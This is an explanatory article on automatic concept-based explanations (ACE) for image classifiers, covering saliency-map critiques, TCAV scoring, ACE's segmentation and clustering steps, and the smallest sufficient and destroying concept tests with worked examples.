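# Automatic concept-based explanations (ACE) and the smallest sufficient and smallest destroying concepts

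## What is a concept-based explanation, and why automate it?

Automatic concept-based explanations (ACE) is a method for explaining image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a class such as "zebra" or "police van". Given a trained classifier and some pictures of one class, ACE picks out visual elements that recur in the pictures, such as a wheel or a patch of striped fur, and ranks them by their importance for the class. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and checked its rankings with two tests. The first finds the smallest set of concepts that still yields the right class when everything else is removed (the smallest sufficient concepts). The second finds the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong (the smallest destroying concepts). It is harder to tell whether passing these tests means that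 the classifier relies on a concept, because that depends on details of how classifiers and their explanations work.

### Classifiers, layers and activations

An image classifier of this kind is a neural network, which is a sequence of layers. The first layer receives the pixel values of a picture. Each later layer computes new numbers from the output of earlier layers, and the last layer produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

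A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a picture. In an image network they usually form a grid, *w* positions wide and *h* high, with *c* values at each position. Flattened into a list, these *m* = *w* × *h* × *c* numbers are the coordinates of a point in *m*-dimensional space. Every picture has such a point at every layer, so one can measure the distance and direction from one picture to another. Concept-based methods mostly work in this space.

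*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local from global explanations. A local explanation accounts for the prediction on a single picture through the model's behaviour near that picture, while a global explanation describes trends across a class or all the data. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a concept's overall effect on a class from its influence on one prediction. The two can differ, since a police logo might matter a great deal for police vans in general but not at all for a van photographed from the side without the logo.

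### What was wrong with heatmaps

The standard local explanation in the late 2010s was the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its estimated importance for the class score. The simplest version takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Other versions multiply that derivative by the pixel's value, add up derivatives along a path from a reference image to the real one (integrated gradients), or discard negative values when passing gradients back through the network (guided backpropagation).

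Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, changed some of these heatmaps without changing the predictions. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits and built a second one for the same digits with a constant *m* added to the input. They altered only the constant term *b* in the first layer to cancel the shift, since *w*·(*x* + *m*) + (*b* − *w*·*m*) = *w*·*x* + *b*. Both networks therefore give identical outputs for corresponding pictures, so their heatmaps should match too. The heatmaps matched for plain derivatives and guided backpropagation but not for derivative times pixel value, and for integrated gradients the result depended on the reference image. The researchers could make chequers appear in the explanation of a digit by using a chequered pattern as the shift.

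Guided backpropagation failed a different check. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and also trained networks on shuffled labels. An explanation of what the network has learned should change substantially under these tests. With random weights, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same maps as before, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network. Plain derivatives passed, as did GradCAM, a method that makes coarser maps from the last convolutional layer.

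Plain derivatives passed both checks, so neither result rules out heatmaps in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation also passes the second check on tasks designed to control for confounding factors, and that this check may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

A more troubling finding was that the maps barely helped people judge what a network relied on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The caption always matched the object in some training sets and was partly or wholly random in others, so a network could learn to use the object, the caption or both. To find out which it used, they removed the captions and measured how far accuracy fell. They then showed heatmaps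 for two of the networks to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked how important the object and the caption were to the model. People got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Those who were wrong were very confident about as often as those who were right. The study used two kinds of heatmap, and whenever one led people to the right answer, the other did not.

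Ghorbani and colleagues later summarised this as people confidently drawing contradictory conclusions from identical explanations. That is somewhat stronger than the reported figures, which show that people were confident even though their accuracy was near chance. Either way, people can confidently draw the wrong conclusion from a heatmap.

Evidence since then is more mixed. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that heatmaps sometimes improve people's performance but often have no effect or make it worse. In tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output, heatmaps helped mostly when the AI was wrong, while in tasks about the image they helped mostly when the AI was right.

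Even a perfectly accurate heatmap shows only where the important pixels are. If it highlights a cat's ears, it doesn't show whether their shape, fur or colour matters. To find out whether ears are important for recognising cats in general, somebody has to look through many heatmaps and generalise by eye.

### TCAV: measuring a concept somebody has chosen

Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative in the same paper: testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. A concept here is something a person would recognise and name, such as stripes, and the result is a single number for a whole class. (The critique of heatmaps and the replacement came largely from one circle. Been Kim, then at Google Brain, is an author of both heatmap critiques above, of TCAV and of ACE.)

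To test whether stripes matter when a network classifies zebras, an analyst gathers a few dozen photographs of striped things and a batch of random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer *l*. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the striped side. Moving an activation in this direction makes it more like those of the striped examples.

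The next step asks what such a move would do to the zebra score. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of picture $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ at picture $x$ is the directional derivative along the CAV $v_C^l$:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = v_C^l \cdot \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)$$

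A positive value means that a tiny step towards stripes raises the zebra score for this picture. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures, $X_k$, for which this happens:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\big[\, S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0 \,\big]$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of pictures in $X_k$, and the bracket equals 1 for a picture with positive sensitivity and 0 otherwise.

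Suppose a layer has only two activations, *a* and *b*, and the linear classifier separates striped from random pictures along the line 0.8*a* + 0.6*b* = 5. A striped shirt with activations (6, 4) gives 7.2 and falls on one side, and a street scene at (2, 1) gives 2.2 and falls on the other. The CAV is (0.8, 0.6). Four zebra photographs might then come out as follows:

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Gradient · CAV | Sign |
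|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | positive |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | positive |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 | positive |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | negative |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score of stripes for zebras is 0.75. The score depends only on each value's sign, so the first photograph contributes no more than the third.

Any set of pictures yields a CAV, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5, the value at which moving towards the concept lowers the class score as often as it raises it. In one layer of an image network, for example, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

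TCAV scores closely followed the approximate ground truth on the captioned pictures, where people could not reliably tell from heatmaps what the network relied on. For cucumbers, the score for the object itself rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did accuracy on pictures without captions. The experiment was small, with four networks and a reported comparison covering two classes, but few explanation methods of the time had been tested against a known answer.

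### Why not leave the choice to people?

TCAV can only assess concepts that somebody thinks to test. For example, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tried. They had reason to try arms because earlier work had generated images of what a network associates with dumbbells, and these showed an arm holding the weight. Without that hint, probably nobody would have thought to collect pictures of arms.

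Ghorbani and colleagues make the same complaint about choosing concepts by hand, in general terms. The space of possible concepts has no clear limit, someone has to find examples of each one, and people may choose the wrong ones because of their own assumptions about the task. ACE keeps the TCAV score but automates the choice of concepts. It cuts the images of a class into segments and clusters the segments by their activations.

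Not everyone wants the choice of concepts automated. In Quanta Magazine's interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), Kim said that automatic discovery was coming but argued for keeping people involved. Medical experts in particular tend to have a list of concepts they care about and would rather test those than receive a list from the machine. The TCAV paper describes such a case, involving a model that grades diabetic eye disease. TCAV gave a relatively high score to one type of aneurysm in the mildest grade of disease, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The model often confused the two grades, and the doctor who saw the result wanted to correct the model.

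An expert who already has a hypothesis can test it with TCAV. Automation is useful when the network has learned something that nobody suspects, since a hand-made list of concepts is least likely to help there. But nobody checks the automatically found concepts beforehand. Bjøru and colleagues note that probes trained without labels can find concepts that matter to the model but that people cannot interpret.

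### Three requirements and a dispute

Ghorbani and colleagues concede that a concept is hard to define precisely. Instead, they list three properties (desiderata) that a concept-based explanation should have.

- **Meaningfulness.** An example of the concept means something on its own, and different people attach similar meanings to it. A single pixel fails, while a patch of pixels that shows a texture or a part of an object can pass.
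- **Coherency.** Examples of one concept look alike and look different from examples of other concepts.
- **Importance.** The concept's presence is necessary for correctly predicting the pictures of the class.

The third item changed before publication. The draft called it "saliency" and did not specify how to measure importance. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, found the word easy to confuse with saliency maps. In the published version, Ghorbani and colleagues call it importance and define it as necessity. The TCAV score does not directly measure this demanding standard, because it uses a derivative, which describes the effect of a tiny step towards a concept rather than the effect of removing it.

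The third NeurIPS reviewer of *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) called the desiderata "ill-defined, inconsistent, and overall vacuous". The reviewer argued that meaningfulness and coherency conflict, because cars are a meaningful concept but two cars can look very different. The reviewer also asked whether a zebra pattern is a high-level concept or just a texture. The first reviewer praised the same passage as a nice, concise section, but the meta-review partly supported the third reviewer's criticism, calling the desiderata somewhat vague.

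The authors did not contest the point and promised to make the discussion shorter and clearer. The same reviewer also thought it harmful to suggest that ACE removes the need for human judgement, since an automatic segmenter can produce garbage and nobody can debug a model with garbage concepts. The authors replied that they aimed to augment human experts and would delete the sentence.

As the car example shows, a cluster of look-alike segments will often be narrower than any everyday word, and the list doesn't specify how narrow a concept may be. Seven years after ACE, methods still differ over what a concept is, as Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. They propose treating a concept as any function that assigns each input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). This definition is precise enough to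 prove theorems with, but it also admits many functions that no person would recognise as a concept, so meaningfulness and coherency still have to be ensured separately.

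## How does ACE find and rank concepts?

ACE cuts the pictures of a class into segments, groups similar segments into clusters and scores each cluster with TCAV. A person could do the first two steps by hand, cutting out every meaningful patch and sorting the patches into groups. Ghorbani and colleagues present the automatic versions as inexpensive substitutes for this manual work. They concede that the concepts can only be as good as the segmentation, the clustering and, above all, the measure of similarity between segments.

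The ACE experiments used Inception-V3, an image network that Google researchers published in 2015, trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. They covered 100 randomly chosen classes, with 50 random training pictures from each. Fifty is a small sample, but an element that is typical of a class usually appears in many of its pictures. For instance, most photographs of police vans show a wheel. TCAV, too, usually needs only 10 to 20 examples per concept. The drawback of the small sample is that ACE can't find rare concepts. An element that appears in one police van out of a hundred will probably be missing from the sample, and if it does appear, ACE will most likely discard it as too infrequent.

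### Cutting the pictures into segments

ACE uses SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) to divide each picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. SLIC spreads a number of centres over the picture, assigns each pixel to a nearby centre of similar colour, moves each centre to the middle of its pixels and repeats. *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, which applies ACE to images of tissue, compares SLIC to k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The main difference is that SLIC searches only a limited area around each centre, so blue paint and equally blue sky at opposite ends of a picture stay in separate patches.

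SLIC does not recognise objects, so one of its segments may contain half a door, or a piece of tyre with some road. Neural networks for semantic segmentation, which assign every pixel to a category such as "car" or "road", would often separate objects more cleanly. Ghorbani and colleagues decided against these networks because they need more computation and most cannot segment the same picture at several levels of detail. They tried several fast superpixel methods instead and chose SLIC for its speed and performance.

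ACE segments each picture at three levels of detail because concepts come in different sizes. It runs SLIC three times, to get 15, 50 and 80 segments, which are meant to capture whole objects, parts of objects, and textures or colours, respectively. In a picture of a police van, the coarsest segmentation might put most of the van's front in one segment, while the finest might separate a headlight from the paint around it. Every pixel belongs to three segments, one from each run.

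This gives 15 + 50 + 80 = 145 segments per picture and about 7,250 for the class. ACE pools the segments from all three cuts, so a concept can include segments of different sizes. In one case, two car windows were in the same cluster although one was twice as big as the other. The numbers 15, 50 and 80 are the same for every class, but Ghorbani and colleagues suggest tuning them in future work, because a natural landscape may contain fewer concepts than a city street.

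### Measuring how similar two segments are

To compare segments, ACE runs each one through the network as a separate image. Inception-V3 only accepts inputs of a fixed size, so ACE first enlarges the segments. The paper's main text describes resizing each segment without keeping its proportions, so a long, thin strip of bumper becomes a square. The appendix describes padding with grey (a pixel value of 117.5 on a scale from 0 to 255). The two descriptions are consistent if ACE stretches the rectangle around a segment to the full input size and fills the area outside the segment with grey. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this shade because, they say, it is the network's default zero value, so the padding should add as little as possible to the network's input.

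ACE then records the activations of each enlarged segment at one layer. The distance between two segments *a* and *b* is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their activations:

$$d(a,b) = \lVert f_l(a) - f_l(b) \rVert$$

Here $f_l$ stands for the part of the network up to layer $l$. The choice of layer affects which segments count as similar. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and found that distances in early layers mostly reflect texture and colour, while distances in later ones are better at matching objects. They chose "mixed_8", the ninth of the network's eleven main blocks, as the best compromise.

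ACE assumes that segments with similar activations also look similar to people. Ghorbani and colleagues base this assumption on earlier research by Zhang and colleagues, which found that distances in the late layers of networks trained on large photo collections are an effective measure of perceived similarity. If the assumption were false, a person might see nothing in common between the segments in a cluster. The cluster would then be useless as an explanation, even if the network did process its segments in similar ways. Ghorbani and colleagues add that the measure works best for classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and proportions, since enlarging the segments changes both.

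In the original experiments, Inception-V3 is both the network being explained and the one used to measure similarity, but these can be different networks. *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (2023), for example, uses ACE to find concepts for training a new model, so that nobody has to label them. One version of the method measures similarity in a late layer of GoogLeNet, an older Google network, whatever model the concepts are for. This is the natural choice if the aim is to imitate human judgements of similarity. Another option is to use the model's own activations, which makes more sense if the aim is to find out what the model treats as alike. ACE's explanations work only if one set of distances serves both aims.

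### Grouping the segments into clusters

ACE groups the segments with k-means, which requires the user to fix the number of clusters in advance. With *K* = 25, the algorithm starts from 25 provisional centres, assigns every segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its segments and repeats until the assignments settle. This reduces the total squared distance between the segments and their centres:

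$$\sum_{j=1}^{25} \; \sum_{s \in C_j} \lVert f_l(s) - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where $C_j$ is the *j*th cluster and $\mu_j$ its centre. With 7,250 segments, the average cluster has 290 members.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two algorithms that do not need a fixed number of clusters. Affinity propagation, which picks representative data points by passing messages between points, typically produced 30 to 70 clusters that then had to be merged by a second clustering step. DBSCAN groups points that lie close together and leaves out isolated ones. The researchers report that k-means followed by a clean-up gave the best results, but they give no figures for the comparison.

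ACE has to clean up the clusters because k-means assigns every segment to one, even segments that resemble no others. It keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre, on the assumption that a segment far from the centre is either meaningless or an example of a concept too rare in these pictures to form its own cluster. In the paper's example, asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so patches of asphalt should form a tight cluster. A patch of grass that appears in only one picture should lie far from the centre of whichever cluster k-means puts it in.

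At most 25 × 40 = 1,000 segments remain after this step, so ACE discards at least 86% of the original 7,250 before it scores anything. Most of the discarded segments could be good examples, because the cut-off depends on rank rather than distance. A cluster of 300 nearly identical patches of asphalt would lose 260 good examples, while a cluster of 40 unrelated segments would lose none.

### Which clusters count as concepts

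Some clusters are tight but still unsuitable. If one photograph shows a van on a large lawn, the many similar pieces of lawn can form a cluster of their own, although grass has little to do with police vans in general. Other clusters have very few members. Ghorbani and colleagues keep a cluster only if it satisfies at least one of three rules:

- **High frequency:** its segments come from more than half of the pictures, which means at least 26 of the 50.
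- **Medium frequency and medium size:** its segments come from more than a quarter of the pictures (at least 13), and it has more segments than there are pictures (over 50).
- **Large size:** it has more than twice as many segments as there are pictures (over 100), however many pictures they come from.

With invented numbers, the rules work like this:

| Cluster | Segments | Pictures they come from | Result |
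|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 400 | 46 | kept, meets all three rules |
| Lettering on the side | 70 | 18 | kept for medium frequency and size |
| Brick walls | 130 | 11 | kept for large size |
| Lawn in one photograph | 60 | 1 | dropped |

The size thresholds in these rules make sense only if they refer to a cluster's size before trimming, although the paper describes the trimming to 40 segments first. If ACE trimmed first, no cluster could have more than 50 segments, let alone 100, so none could pass either of the rules that involve size. Only clusters whose 40 most central segments came from at least 26 different pictures would survive. In the table, the lettering and the brick walls would both be dropped, and asphalt would stay only if its central segments came from enough pictures.

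On that reading, the filter is fairly lenient. The average cluster starts with 290 segments, so a cluster with just over a third as many passes on size alone. The rule still excludes most clusters from a single photograph, because one photograph yields only 145 segments and about 70% of them would have to be in the same cluster. Anyone who reimplements ACE from the paper's description has to choose the order of the steps, and following the paper's order literally can produce a much shorter list of concepts.

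These rules select concepts that are frequent and coherent, whether or not the network uses them to recognise the class. Asphalt passes because it is common and looks much the same everywhere. ACE measures each concept's importance in the last step.

### Scoring and ranking the clusters

ACE scores each remaining cluster with TCAV, using the cluster's segments in place of the example pictures that a person would otherwise collect. It then sorts the clusters from highest to lowest score. Ghorbani and colleagues note that any other measure of a concept's importance could replace TCAV.

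The score depends partly on the random pictures that TCAV contrasts with the segments. If many of them happen to show roads, for example, the boundary between them and the asphalt segments shifts, and the concept activation vector points in a slightly different direction. TCAV therefore uses many sets of random pictures and tests whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. The test can also compare these scores with those of artificial "concepts" made of random pictures.

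For a comparison with 0.5, the usual statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{q} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average score over *n* random sets and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose a cluster averages 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 20 random sets, *t* is about 2.7, just short of the 2.86 required for significance at the 0.01 level. With 40 sets, the same average and spread give a *t* of about 3.8, well above the required 2.71. Adding sets does not make the concept more important to the network, but it makes a weak effect easier to distinguish from noise.

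*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* applies the test to concepts that people had chosen. A classifier sorted images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. The researchers tested two concepts, polyps and medical instruments, with 20 pairs of example sets. For the abnormal class, polyps scored 1 every time. Instruments, which appeared in both normal and abnormal images, had no significant score.

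ACE's significance test repeats the scoring with different random pictures but the same segments from the cluster. A significant result therefore means that the score does not depend on a lucky choice of random pictures. The test doesn't check whether ACE would find the same cluster, or give it the same score, if it started from 50 other photographs of police vans.

### The released code and other versions

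The example in the researchers' published code, *ACE* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019), differs from the experiments in the paper. It explains the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet (spelled "GoogleNet" in the code) instead of Inception-V3, and uses the layer "mixed4c" instead of "mixed_8". The code supports both networks but includes trained weights only for GoogLeNet, so anyone who just follows the instructions will explain a different network from the one in the paper. Because "mixed4c" is in the middle of the network rather than near its end, the researchers' findings about early and late layers suggest that the example groups segments somewhat more by texture and colour, and somewhat less by what they depict.

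The example uses 40 random comparison sets, and Ghorbani and colleagues recommend more than 20. Each set is a folder of 50 to 500 random ImageNet pictures. The user must also supply a folder of pictures of the class and another folder of random pictures, which makes 42 folders. At 500 pictures per set, the comparison sets contain 20,000 pictures, although the concepts come from about 50 pictures. If all 25 clusters passed the filter, ACE would train 25 × 40 = 1,000 linear classifiers to rank the concepts of a single class.

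To use ACE on a different network, a user has to write a small wrapper that supplies the network's input size, the class number, the activations at the chosen layer, and the gradient of the class score with respect to those activations. ACE therefore needs access to the inside of a network and cannot explain a commercial model that only returns its predictions. With that access, it can run on many image networks. *FACE* (2025), which introduces a newer method of concept extraction, included ACE in its comparisons and ran it on ResNet-34 with 10,000 ImageNet pictures.

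Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, built ACE into an interactive tool for people without expertise in AI. They also used GoogLeNet's "mixed4c" layer and kept the 50 pictures and three levels of segmentation, but set k-means to only 10 clusters. For each concept, they averaged the TCAV scores from 20 random sets and tested them against 0.5 with a threshold of 0.01. This produced 1,211 concepts across 143 random ImageNet classes, about 8.5 per class.

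ACE treats each class separately, so the same thing often appears more than once among its many concepts. For example, the snow behind huskies and the snow behind wolves become two concepts with no link between them. Huang and colleagues therefore added another round of clustering to group similar concepts from different classes. *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* similarly runs k-means on the centres of the concepts from all classes.

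ACE's three highest-ranked concepts for zebras were all stripe patterns, and lower-ranked ones included noise and background such as desert or grassland. The list for "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat, made much less sense. Many of its concepts were scraps with no recognisable theme, and most of them counted against the class. The concept that counted against it most strongly was a pattern of tiger stripes. Huang and colleagues traced this to errors in ImageNet, where some pictures labelled "tiger cat" actually show tigers. ACE had found stripes that recurred in the pictures it received, but moving the activations towards them tended to lower the score for "tiger cat".

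## What are the smallest sufficient and smallest destroying concepts?

A high TCAV score means that small steps towards a concept tend to raise the class score. It doesn't show whether the network would still recognise a police van with its wheels covered, or from the wheels alone. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also tested their rankings by showing and hiding whole concepts, using two measures adapted from earlier work on pixels.

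### Regions of a single picture

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, defined the measures for one picture at a time. One of their examples is a classifier whose polar bear pictures are the only ones with snow. It could label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear, so high accuracy doesn't reveal which of the two it uses. To find out, one can look for two regions of a picture:

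- **Smallest sufficient region:** the smallest part that allows a confident classification on its own.
- **Smallest destroying region:** the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

These regions can differ a lot. In a photograph of seals, the smallest sufficient region was a tiny area with parts of one seal's face and its whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier was over 90% confident that it showed a seal. The smallest destroying region was much larger, because the classifier could still identify the class from any seal left visible.

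Dabkowski and Gal wanted a single region that does well on both measures. They represent it as a mask *M*, which gives each pixel a number from 0 (remove) to 1 (keep). Applying the mask to a picture *X* produces an edited picture:

$$\Phi(X, M) = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M)$$

Here *A* is a replacement image, such as a heavily blurred copy of *X*, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Let $p_{\text{keep}}$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class *c* for this edited picture, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ the probability with the mask inverted (1 − *M*), so that only the rest of the picture is left. The best mask for the class is the one that minimises

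$$\lambda_1 TV(M) + \lambda_2 AV(M) - \log p_{\text{keep}} + \lambda_3 \, p_{\text{rest}}^{\lambda_4}$$

The four terms do different jobs:

- $TV(M)$, the total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. It is large for ragged masks, so minimising it makes the mask smooth.
- $AV(M)$ is the average mask value, which is roughly the share of the picture that the mask keeps.
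- $-\log p_{\text{keep}}$ covers sufficiency. It is about 0.1 if the classifier gives the class a probability of 90% from the kept region alone, and 2.3 if the probability is 10%.
- $p_{\text{rest}}^{\lambda_4}$ covers destruction. It is small if the classifier no longer finds the class once the region is gone.

For ImageNet, Dabkowski and Gal set $\lambda_1 = 10$, $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$. The exponent $\lambda_4$ makes it worth removing even the last traces of the object. Cutting the remaining probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the objective by 0.63 with the exponent, but by only 0.045 without it.

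The published weight for area looks too small. The area penalty is an average between 0 and 1 multiplied by 0.001, so it can never exceed 0.001, even for a mask that keeps the entire picture. The researchers' masks fit the objects closely, so they presumably scaled the area differently in practice.

Fong and Vedaldi, who worked on the same problem at the same time, looked only for the destroying region and optimised a new mask for every picture, which usually takes more than 100 iterations. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network on 250,000 ImageNet pictures to predict the mask in one pass, which let them process about 100 pictures per second. But their mask is a compromise between the two regions. In the seal photograph, a mask that keeps only the whiskers would do badly on the last term, so the best mask has to be closer in size to the destroying region.

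### From pixels to concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the regions in the two measures with concepts, giving the smallest sufficient concepts (SSC) and the smallest destroying concepts (SDC). They acknowledge that the original measures explain single pictures, but argue that the main idea can also be used to evaluate an explanation of a whole class.

For the tests, they took 1,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set, which belong to the same 100 classes but weren't used to find the concepts. They cut up each picture as ACE does and assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. Every segment counts as an example of some concept, even if it doesn't closely resemble any of them. They then added or removed the concepts in order of their TCAV scores and measured the network's accuracy as they did so.

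Searching over concepts instead of regions limits what the tests can find. For example, they can show that whiskers are enough to recognise a seal only if ACE has already produced a whisker concept, whereas a search over regions could show this without one.

ACE's version also drops the requirement of confidence, since accuracy depends only on which class comes first. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes a picture that ResNet50, an image network from 2015, labels as a washbasin with 60% confidence. A very small set of its pixels still produces the label "washbasin", but with only 4% confidence. This set is sufficient by ACE's standard, but it would hardly meet Dabkowski and Gal's requirement of a confident classification.

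### Formal definitions

Let *C* be the set of concepts that ACE found for a class, and *x* a picture of that class. For any set of concepts *S*, let $v_x(S) = 1$ if the network classifies the picture correctly when only the concepts in *S* are visible, and 0 if it doesn't. Assume that $v_x(C) = 1$ and $v_x(\emptyset) = 0$, so the network is right about the full picture and wrong about an empty one. Then

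$$SSC(x) \in \arg\min_{S \subseteq C} \{\, |S| : v_x(S) = 1 \,\}$$

$$SDC(x) \in \arg\min_{D \subseteq C} \{\, |D| : v_x(C \setminus D) = 0 \,\}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of concepts in *S*, and $C \setminus D$ means all concepts except those in *D*. The symbol ∈ allows for ties, because several sets can have the same smallest size.

These definitions assume that hiding the concepts in *D* is the same as showing only the others. That is true if each pixel belongs to one concept, but in ACE each pixel belongs to three segments of different sizes, which can belong to three different concepts. The rim of a wheel might be part of the "wheel" concept in one segmentation and of a "front of van" concept in another. If "wheel" is hidden and "front of van" is shown, the rim could be either hidden or visible. Ghorbani and colleagues don't give a rule for such cases, and different rules could lead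 to different results.

"Smallest" can also mean either that no concept can be dropped from the set or that no other such set has fewer concepts. Suppose a model can recognize a police van in a picture from either a wheel alone or a window and a logo together. The set {window, logo} is minimal because neither concept can be dropped, but it isn't the smallest sufficient set, because {wheel} has only one member. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines sufficient and destroying sets of concepts in the first, weaker sense. Such sets are easier to find, because one can start with all concepts and keep dropping any that the prediction doesn't need.

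However, the result depends on the order in which one tries to drop the concepts. In the example above, trying to drop the wheel first leaves {window, logo}, while trying the window or logo first leaves {wheel}. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) point out this dependence in *OPTIMUS-Prime* for a similar procedure that treats neurons near the end of a network as concepts. Finding a set with the fewest concepts is a combinatorial problem, which they say becomes impractical when there are many concepts.

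### The fixed-order shortcut

ACE's tests add or remove concepts in one fixed order and don't search for the smallest sets. With 25 concepts, this takes at most 25 runs of the network per picture in each direction. Each picture has 33,554,432 possible subsets of concepts, and checking only those with one to five concepts would take up to 68,405 runs.

If the ranking is $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$, the tests effectively find these two numbers for each picture:

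$$a(x) = \min\{\, k : v_x(\{c_1, \dots, c_k\}) = 1 \,\}$$

$$b(x) = \min\{\, k : v_x(\{c_{k+1}, \dots, c_n\}) = 0 \,\}$$

The top *a*(*x*) concepts are one sufficient set, but there may be a smaller one elsewhere in the ranking. The same goes for the top *b*(*x*) concepts and destroying sets. The numbers are therefore upper bounds:

$$|SSC(x)| \le a(x), \qquad |SDC(x)| \le b(x)$$

To summarise many pictures, Ghorbani and colleagues plot the accuracy after each step. When concepts are added, the height of this insertion curve at *k* is the share of pictures that the network gets right from the top *k* concepts:

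$$\text{Acc}(k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} v_x(\{c_1, \dots, c_k\})$$

Each of these pictures has a sufficient set of at most *k* concepts. Other pictures may have one too, made up of lower-ranked concepts, so the curve can understate how often a few concepts are enough. Likewise, the deletion curve can understate how often removing a few concepts would cause an error.

A steep curve is therefore good evidence that small sets exist, but a shallow one may mean either that the network needs many concepts or that the ranking put the wrong ones first. Ghorbani and colleagues also plotted curves for a random order and for the reverse of ACE's ranking. These comparisons show whether ACE's ranking is better than chance, but not how far it is from the best possible order.

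No single order is likely to be best for every picture. If "logo" comes first and a van has no visible logo, the first step changes nothing in that picture but still adds 1 to its counts. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) presents a later method that deals with this limitation, and notes that ACE doesn't measure relevance for individual pictures. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) removes concepts in a separate order for each picture, starting with those most relevant to it.

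Even when the concepts are ranked perfectly for the class, a set that is sufficient for every picture can require more concepts than a set for any single picture. Suppose the network recognises half of all police vans only by their wheels and the other half only by their logos. Each picture has a sufficient set of one concept, but the smallest set that is sufficient for all of them has two.

### Wheels, logos and asphalt

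The sizes of the SSC and SDC depend on how the network combines its evidence. Suppose a picture contains a wheel, a logo and asphalt, and the network classifies it correctly whenever the wheel or the logo is visible, with or without the asphalt. Either the wheel or the logo is sufficient alone, so the SSC has one member. Destroying the prediction requires removing both, so the SDC has two.

If the network instead needs both the wheel and the logo, the smallest sufficient set contains both, and removing either one causes an error. The table shows the true sizes for both cases, followed by the counts that three rankings would give.

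| | Wheel or logo is enough | Wheel and logo are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| True size of SSC | 1 | 2 |
| True size of SDC | 2 | 1 |
| Order wheel, logo, asphalt | 1 to suffice, 2 to destroy | 2 to suffice, 1 to destroy |
| Order asphalt, wheel, logo | 2 to suffice, 3 to destroy | 3 to suffice, 2 to destroy |
| Order wheel, asphalt, logo | 1 to suffice, 3 to destroy | 3 to suffice, 1 to destroy |

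Ranking asphalt first adds 1 to every count, because the first step is wasted. Ranking it second adds 1 to only one count. If either the wheel or the logo is enough for a correct prediction, the insertion test ends before asphalt is added, so only the deletion count rises. If both are needed, the deletion test ends before asphalt is removed, so only the insertion count rises. A ranking can therefore get the best possible score on one test despite a mistake that shows up on the other.

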